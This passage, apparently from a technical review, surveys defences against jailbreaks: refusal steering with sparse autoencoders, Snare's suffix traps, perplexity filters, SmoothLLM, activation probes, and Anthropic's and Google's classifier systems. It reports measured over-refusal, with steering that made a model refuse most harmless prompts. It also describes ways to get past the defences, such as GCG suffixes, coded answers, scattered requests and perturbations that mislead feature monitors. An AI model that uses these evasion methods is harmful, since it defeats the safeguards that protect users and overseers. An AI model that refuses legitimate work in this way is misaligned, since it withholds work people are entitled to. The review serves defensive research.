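Sparse autoencoders can be used to strengthen refusal without retraining the model. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder on one layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. They listed the features that were active while the model refused a single dangerous request, which gave fewer than 100 candidates. They then raised each candidate's activation separately on 250 test prompts and kept the feature that most consistently increased refusals.

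To steer the model, they fixed this feature's activation at a constant $c$ and left all the others alone. If $z_j$ is the feature's normal activation and $d_j$ its direction in the decoder, the new activation of the layer is

$$h' = h + (c - z_j)\,d_j.$$

The intervention therefore shifts activations along a single direction, and the shift is largest where the feature is normally inactive. With $c = 12$, the shift is 4 for a token where the feature is already at 8, and 12 for a token in an algebra problem, where the feature is probably at zero. Activations on harmless prompts are likely to change the most.

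O'Brien and colleagues compared steering at two strengths against a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. All figures in the table are percentages. The multi-turn attacks build up to a harmful request over a conversation.

| Intervention | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
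| None | 58.3 | 6.0 | 55.9 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| System prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 29.4 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Feature fixed at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 42.7 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature fixed at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 32.6 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

Stronger steering made the model refuse nearly all the harmful prompts, but also most of the harmless ones. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by more than half. On MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%, it scored 36.0% and was heavily biased toward option C. The researchers found no refusals in the answers to these tests, so the model was getting more questions wrong.

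Amplifying a feature unrelated to refusal can also reduce accuracy. Amplifying one for Western philosophy could lower it even further than amplifying the refusal feature did. Steering Llama 3.1 8B towards refusal similarly raised refusals of harmful prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 78.9% to 60.7%. In Arditi and colleagues' experiments, removing the refusal direction barely affected MMLU scores. Removing a component that is small on most prompts changes the activations little, whereas fixing a feature at a high value changes them on every prompt.

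A plain system prompt matched the stronger steering on multi-turn attacks and left accuracy almost unchanged, without needing an autoencoder. It helped much less against harmful prompts sent in a single message. On a second set of harmless prompts, chosen to sound dangerous, it also produced more refusals than steering did (55.2% against 45.6%). O'Brien and colleagues did not test whether the autoencoder found a better direction than a simple difference of means, which takes much less compute. They suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as possibly harmful. This would leave most harmless prompts unaffected, but the defence would depend on the classifier.

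### Setting traps for the suffix search

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Snare*, defend against the search for a suffix rather than the suffix. They choose 100 rare strings as traps and train a small adapter (a set of additional weights) that steers automated searches towards them. An attacker should then either get stuck on suffixes that don't work or end up with one that contains a trap, which a simple filter can recognise.

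One term of the training loss targets the gradient scores that GCG uses to choose its replacements, where a lower score looks better to the attacker. If $G[v]$ is the score of token $v$ and $v^{*}$ is a trap, the term is

$$\max\Big(0,\ G[v^{*}] - \min_{v\neq v^{*}} G[v] + \delta\Big).$$

Suppose the trap scores −0.5, the best other token scores −0.8 and the margin $\delta$ is 0.2. The loss is then 0.5 and reaches zero when the trap's score falls to −1.0. Another term trains the model, when a trap is present, to give a harmless answer without refusing. Many attacks stop as soon as the model doesn't refuse, so this can make them stop too early.

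Du and colleagues tested five attacks on three open models and report that Snare lowered the success rate from 53% to 1%. The 1% figure excludes successful jailbreaks that contained a trap. Including those, the attacks produced 124 harmful answers in 1,500 attempts, or 8.3%, and 109 of them were traceable. A drop from 53% to 8.3% is still large, but the 1% figure holds only if a filter catches every suffix containing a trap. A single trap token is enough for the filter to flag a prompt. The researchers suggest setting its threshold at the 80th percentile of ordinary prompts, which could flag up to a fifth of them.

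The reported near-zero transfer is between a model and its own copy with the adapter. Suffixes optimised on the original model never worked on the adapted copy. This provides little evidence about transfer between models trained by different developers. A suffix tuned to one exact set of weights might also fail after many kinds of further training. The experiment doesn't test for this with a control adapter of the same size, trained on ordinary data without traps.

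Results across different models were mixed. Du and colleagues searched for suffixes on the three models with and without the adapter, then tried those suffixes on four other open models and three commercial ones. The table shows average success rates in percent.

| Source model | Open targets, before | Open targets, with Snare | Commercial targets, before | Commercial targets, with Snare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
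| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.0 | 14.5 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.8 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 10.7 |
| Vicuna 13B | 16.0 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Transfer from Llama 3 fell for both groups of targets. Suffixes from the defended Qwen model worked slightly better on other open models than those from the undefended one, mainly because the success rate on one target rose from 25% to 51%.

Snare relies on knowledge of how attackers search, not on any finding about refusal or features. Guard models, which can read the prompt before the main model answers, also need no knowledge of the main model's activations. In the same comparison, attacks succeeded 26% of the time against Llama Guard but almost never against GuardReasoner and WildGuard. Snare's advantage over these guard models is that its adapter takes about 16 megabytes of memory, while they take thousands.

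A defence that misleads one search method could leave working suffixes that another method could find. Du and colleagues' results give some evidence against this, because an attack that makes random changes without using gradients also did much worse. It succeeded 77% to 94% of the time on the undefended models, but only 5% of the time on the defended ones (15 of 300, including traceable cases). However, the researchers didn't adapt this attack to the defence.

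Their adaptive tests used only GCG on Qwen. Even an attacker who knew and avoided every trap had no success on 25 harmful prompts, and longer searches didn't help. But GCG was weak on this model even without the defence, succeeding on 16% of a sample of 25 prompts and 28% of the full 100. Zero successes in 25 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%, at the 95% confidence level.

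Du and colleagues' experiments on the training loss raise a further doubt about why Snare works. GCG's success rate stayed at zero when they left out any one term of the loss, and also when they left out two at once. The terms may be interchangeable, or almost any adapter may be enough to stop an attack as weak as GCG. Repeating the test with the random-change attack, adapted to avoid the traps, would be more informative because that attack starts from a 94% success rate on the same model.

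## Detecting adversarial inputs from activations

A developer can add a detector that flags adversarial inputs instead of making the model resist them. The earliest detectors for adversarial suffixes used only text. Newer ones use activations that the model already computes, so they add very little computation.

### Filters for improbable text

GCG suffixes are usually gibberish, and language models give gibberish a low probability. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, built a filter on this fact. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, they computed the log perplexity,

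$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

and flagged the prompt if the result exceeded a threshold $T$. A long request can hide a short suffix from this filter. If 80 ordinary tokens average 3 and 20 gibberish tokens average 9, the whole prompt averages 4.2, which may not stand out. A second version therefore checked each chunk of ten tokens separately, so that a chunk inside the suffix would still score about 9.

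Jain and colleagues set $T$ at the highest value among AdvBench requests without suffixes. On five open chat models, the chunked filter caught every GCG suffix, and the simple filter missed 1% on a single model. But the simple filter also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the chunked filter flagged 8.9%. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon, 2023) reported that a classifier using both prompt length and perplexity resolved the false alarms and still caught most attacks in its test set.

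Attacks written in probable text are harder to detect. Jain and colleagues changed the GCG search to favour probable text, but it was difficult to find suffixes that were both probable and effective. When 20% of the suffixes could pass the chunked filter, they worked no better than no suffix. That result depended on the search methods of 2023. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested a newer automated attack, BEAST, on Qwen2.5 models. BEAST raised the average perplexity of only 9 of 21 prompts and the maximum perplexity of only 2. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings and poorly against one that produces readable text. A harmful request in plain English also passes Jain and colleagues' filter, because they chose $T$ to let such requests through.

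### Voting over altered copies

Adversarial suffixes also tend to stop working when a few of their characters change. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that randomly altering 10% of a suffix's characters could cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna and Llama 2 to below 1%. The SmoothLLM defense makes $N$ copies of a prompt, alters random characters throughout each copy and runs the model on all of them. A judge then decides which responses are jailbroken. If more than half are, SmoothLLM returns a jailbroken response; otherwise it returns one that isn't.

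Let $\alpha$ be the probability that an altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. With an odd number of copies, the defence works with probability

$$\sum_{t=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

Voting makes the more common outcome more likely. If $\alpha$ is 0.8, one copy gives 80% protection and five copies give 94%. But if the attack still works after most typos and $\alpha$ is only 0.3, five copies lower the protection from 30% to 16%. Robey and colleagues also derived a formula for $\alpha$ under the simplifying assumption that a suffix keeps working until a fixed number of characters have changed, then always fails.

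SmoothLLM reduced the success rates of two other suffix attacks to near zero and also lowered PAIR's success rate. Running several copies of the prompt multiplies the computation, and the random changes can worsen answers to ordinary prompts, a decline that Robey and colleagues call modest but not negligible. In Brittlebench, typos alone lowered the accuracy of some frontier models by several points.

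Attacks that work through meaning can bypass defences aimed at tokens, according to *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (2025). For this reason, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) uses changes that preserve meaning instead of typos, and a small trained network chooses which change to apply to each prompt. Such defences usually need a second language model to paraphrase or judge. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out that the second model adds computation and may itself need defending.

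### From an activation to an alarm

A linear probe can look for signs of a harmful request in the model's activations, however the request is worded. It turns an activation $h$ into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for prompts labelled harmful and low for those labelled harmless. The harmless prompts should include some that resemble attacks, such as questions about how a famous security breach happened. Otherwise the probe may learn to detect the topic.

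The probe raises an alarm when $p$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Suppose $w = (1.5, -0.5)$, $b = -1$ and a prompt's activation is $h = (2, 1)$. Then $w^{\top}h + b = 1.5$ and $p$ is about 0.82, so the prompt triggers an alarm at $\tau = 0.8$ but not at $\tau = 0.9$. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the probe to miss more attacks.

False alarms matter a great deal because attacks are rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and a probe catches 90% of attacks while flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts. Out of a million prompts, 100 are attacks, and the probe flags 90 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless prompts. The share of flags that are real is

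$$\frac{90}{90+1000} \approx 8\%.$$

Catching every attack would raise the share of flags that are real attacks to only 9%. For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 harmless prompts.

Many studies evaluate probes by AUROC, which measures how well a probe ranks attacks above harmless prompts and doesn't depend on a threshold. A probe with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms. A high AUROC also doesn't show what the probe detects. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, notes that a detector with an AUROC of 0.998 may not be identifying malicious content.

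The false-alarm rate can also change when a developer updates the model and keeps the old probe. If an update raised every prompt's score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, but more harmless prompts would exceed the threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that ordinary updates to released models shifted the false-alarm rate in this way while AUROC changed little. The shift was not always large, and between Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version the rate stayed within a factor of two. Checking the ranking after an update missed most of the damaging cases, but estimating the false-alarm rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most of them.

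### Anthropic's two-stage system

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers. Attackers got past both by scattering a request through a longer text or having the model answer in coded language. Such tricks also made the model less capable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that one trick cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%.

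Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with its prompt. This classifier used 50% more compute, so they looked for a lighter first stage that would send it only suspicious exchanges. They eventually used a linear probe on the activations at all layers, which gives a new score at every token as the model writes.

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange may start harmlessly. An ordinary loss would penalise the probe for scoring that start as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, and gave most weight to the positions where the average was highest:

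$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}.$$

Here $y$ is the label for the exchange, and BCE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the prediction matches the label. If the averages at three positions are −4, −4 and 3, the third gets 99.8% of the weight, so scoring the first two as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a single confident false alarm.

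Such a probe takes very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one on Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of attacks when tested on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack attempts. This nearly matched the result of a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although the probe flagged harmless science questions more often.

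Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, which suggests that the activations contain information the text classifiers don't use. Some of the difference may also be because the probe uses a different model.

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block. The table compares this system with earlier ones. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

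| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and well supported. The evidence for better robustness is weaker because it rests on the single vulnerability that testers found in the final system. If that system had been as vulnerable as the one in the first row, they would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and at most one about 12% of the time, assuming independent discoveries. If it had been as vulnerable as the two-stage system without a probe, they would have found at most one about half the time.

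Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Nobody in the bounty programme fully broke the earlier two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The final system's refusal rate comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, in a shadow deployment, which scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%, including any real attacks. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% for the original 2025 system, but the version they retested refused only 0.073%. If one exchange in 10,000 were an attack, at most one in five flags would mark a real attack.

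### Probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The probes use activations from one middle layer and check only the prompt. The work informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini, but the error rates below come from test sets, not from that deployment.

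The main difficulty was length. A simple probe averages its score over all tokens, so a short harmful request has almost no effect on the average of a prompt with 900,000 tokens. Taking the highest score instead solves that problem but creates another, because a long harmless prompt has many chances to produce one high score by accident. Kramár and colleagues settled on a compromise that computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens,

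$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j},$$

and keeps the highest result. Here $v_j$ is the score for token $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is a learned weight for its importance.

The table compares three probes against Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier. The first three rows show the percentage of harmless prompts flagged, and the others show the percentage of attacks missed. The known jailbreaks are the short attacks modified with published methods, including adversarial suffixes.

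| | Average over tokens | Highest moving average | Window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.41 | 16.78 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5 | 13.55 | 1.23 | 0.7 |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69 | 11.37 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Long attacks missed | 99.13 | 1.73 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
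| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.48 | 2.95 | 2.41 | 8.74 |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model missed | 47.56 | 14.15 | 42.46 | 20.65 |

Adding jailbreaks to the short attacks made the averaging probe miss far more of them, but made the other two probes miss fewer. For suffixes, this may be because the model's architecture prevents a suffix from changing activations at the tokens before it. The added text can therefore lower a probe's average score, but it can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged. Taking the maximum doesn't give the same protection against attacks that reword the request, and the window probe missed 42.46% of those.

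The window probe isn't accurate enough to block prompts by itself. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1.3% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks, given its error rates on short prompts. It is more useful as a first stage. When Kramár and colleagues sent the 8% of prompts the probe was least certain about to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either alone, though the error bars were wide. The probe by itself cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model.

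Training probes on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short prompts. The best probe designs did almost as well when trained only on short ones.

### Whether named features improve a probe

A probe's weights don't reveal which concepts it relies on. A probe on sparse-autoencoder features would be easier to inspect, and it might also need less training data if the features already match the concepts of interest. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested such probes on 113 classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments with Llama 3.1 8B.

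For each task, the researchers found the autoencoder features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on up to 128 of them. They compared these probes with five standard methods that use raw activations. Because one of many methods will sometimes score best by luck, they chose the best method for each task on validation data and measured it on separate test data. They did this with and without the autoencoder probes among the options. Including the probes slightly lowered average performance and didn't help when training data were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

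Autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary ones when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. One feature identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. The feature did not activate on the French phrase at all. A detector built on such a feature could miss a dangerous request because it was in another language.

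Inspecting the features did reveal problems in the data. In a task to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's, a successful feature activated mainly on punctuation, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. But the researchers found the same problem with ordinary probes by looking at the highest-scoring tokens. Autoencoders had one clearer success, on a grammar dataset with many wrong labels, where a single feature classified the mislabelled sentences considerably better than an ordinary probe trained on the same labels.

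Earlier evidence for autoencoder probes may have come from weak comparisons. Kantamneni and colleagues found that autoencoder probes using features from all tokens won on 19.6% of tasks against ordinary probes using only the last token. This fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also used all tokens. The tasks didn't test jailbreak detection, so autoencoders might still help there, but a developer would need to compare them with an equally well-designed probe on raw activations.

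### When a small change alters the reading

An attacker can also perturb the readings themselves, so that a monitor misrepresents the prompt. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) adapted GCG to look for a single-token change that would alter the autoencoder's features. They tested two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B. They measured the overlap between two prompts as the share of their most active features that they had in common, much as Huh and colleagues compared lists of nearest neighbours.

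Li and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B harmful requests and found that changing one token reduced the feature overlap with the original prompt to roughly 20–30%. Another kind of search nearly doubled the overlap with an unrelated prompt. They could also switch off about 90% of the individual features they targeted. The changed prompts altered other models' features too, though less strongly.

Some of this instability occurs without an attack. Replacing one word with a synonym lowered the overlap to between 66% and 73%, depending on the model and autoencoder, although it never switched the selected individual features on or off. The overlap probably falls because autoencoders set weak features to zero. If a feature needs a value of 1 to count as active, a drop from 1.02 to 0.98 removes it completely, even though the underlying activation has barely changed. Comparisons of prompts by their most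 active features are therefore likely to show some differences even when the prompts mean the same thing.

Probes on raw activations were much more stable in these experiments. Li and colleagues trained probes to recognise four properties, including harmfulness and positive sentiment, then tested them on the changed prompts. The share of harmful prompts that the probes missed rose by 2.3 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B, by 0.8 for Gemma 2 9B and not at all for Llama 3 8B. Across all four properties, the largest increase was 4.5 points.

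This comparison favours the raw probes, however, because the search targeted the autoencoder's features, not the probes' scores. Adaptive attacks have also defeated activation detectors, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce such attacks' success rate.
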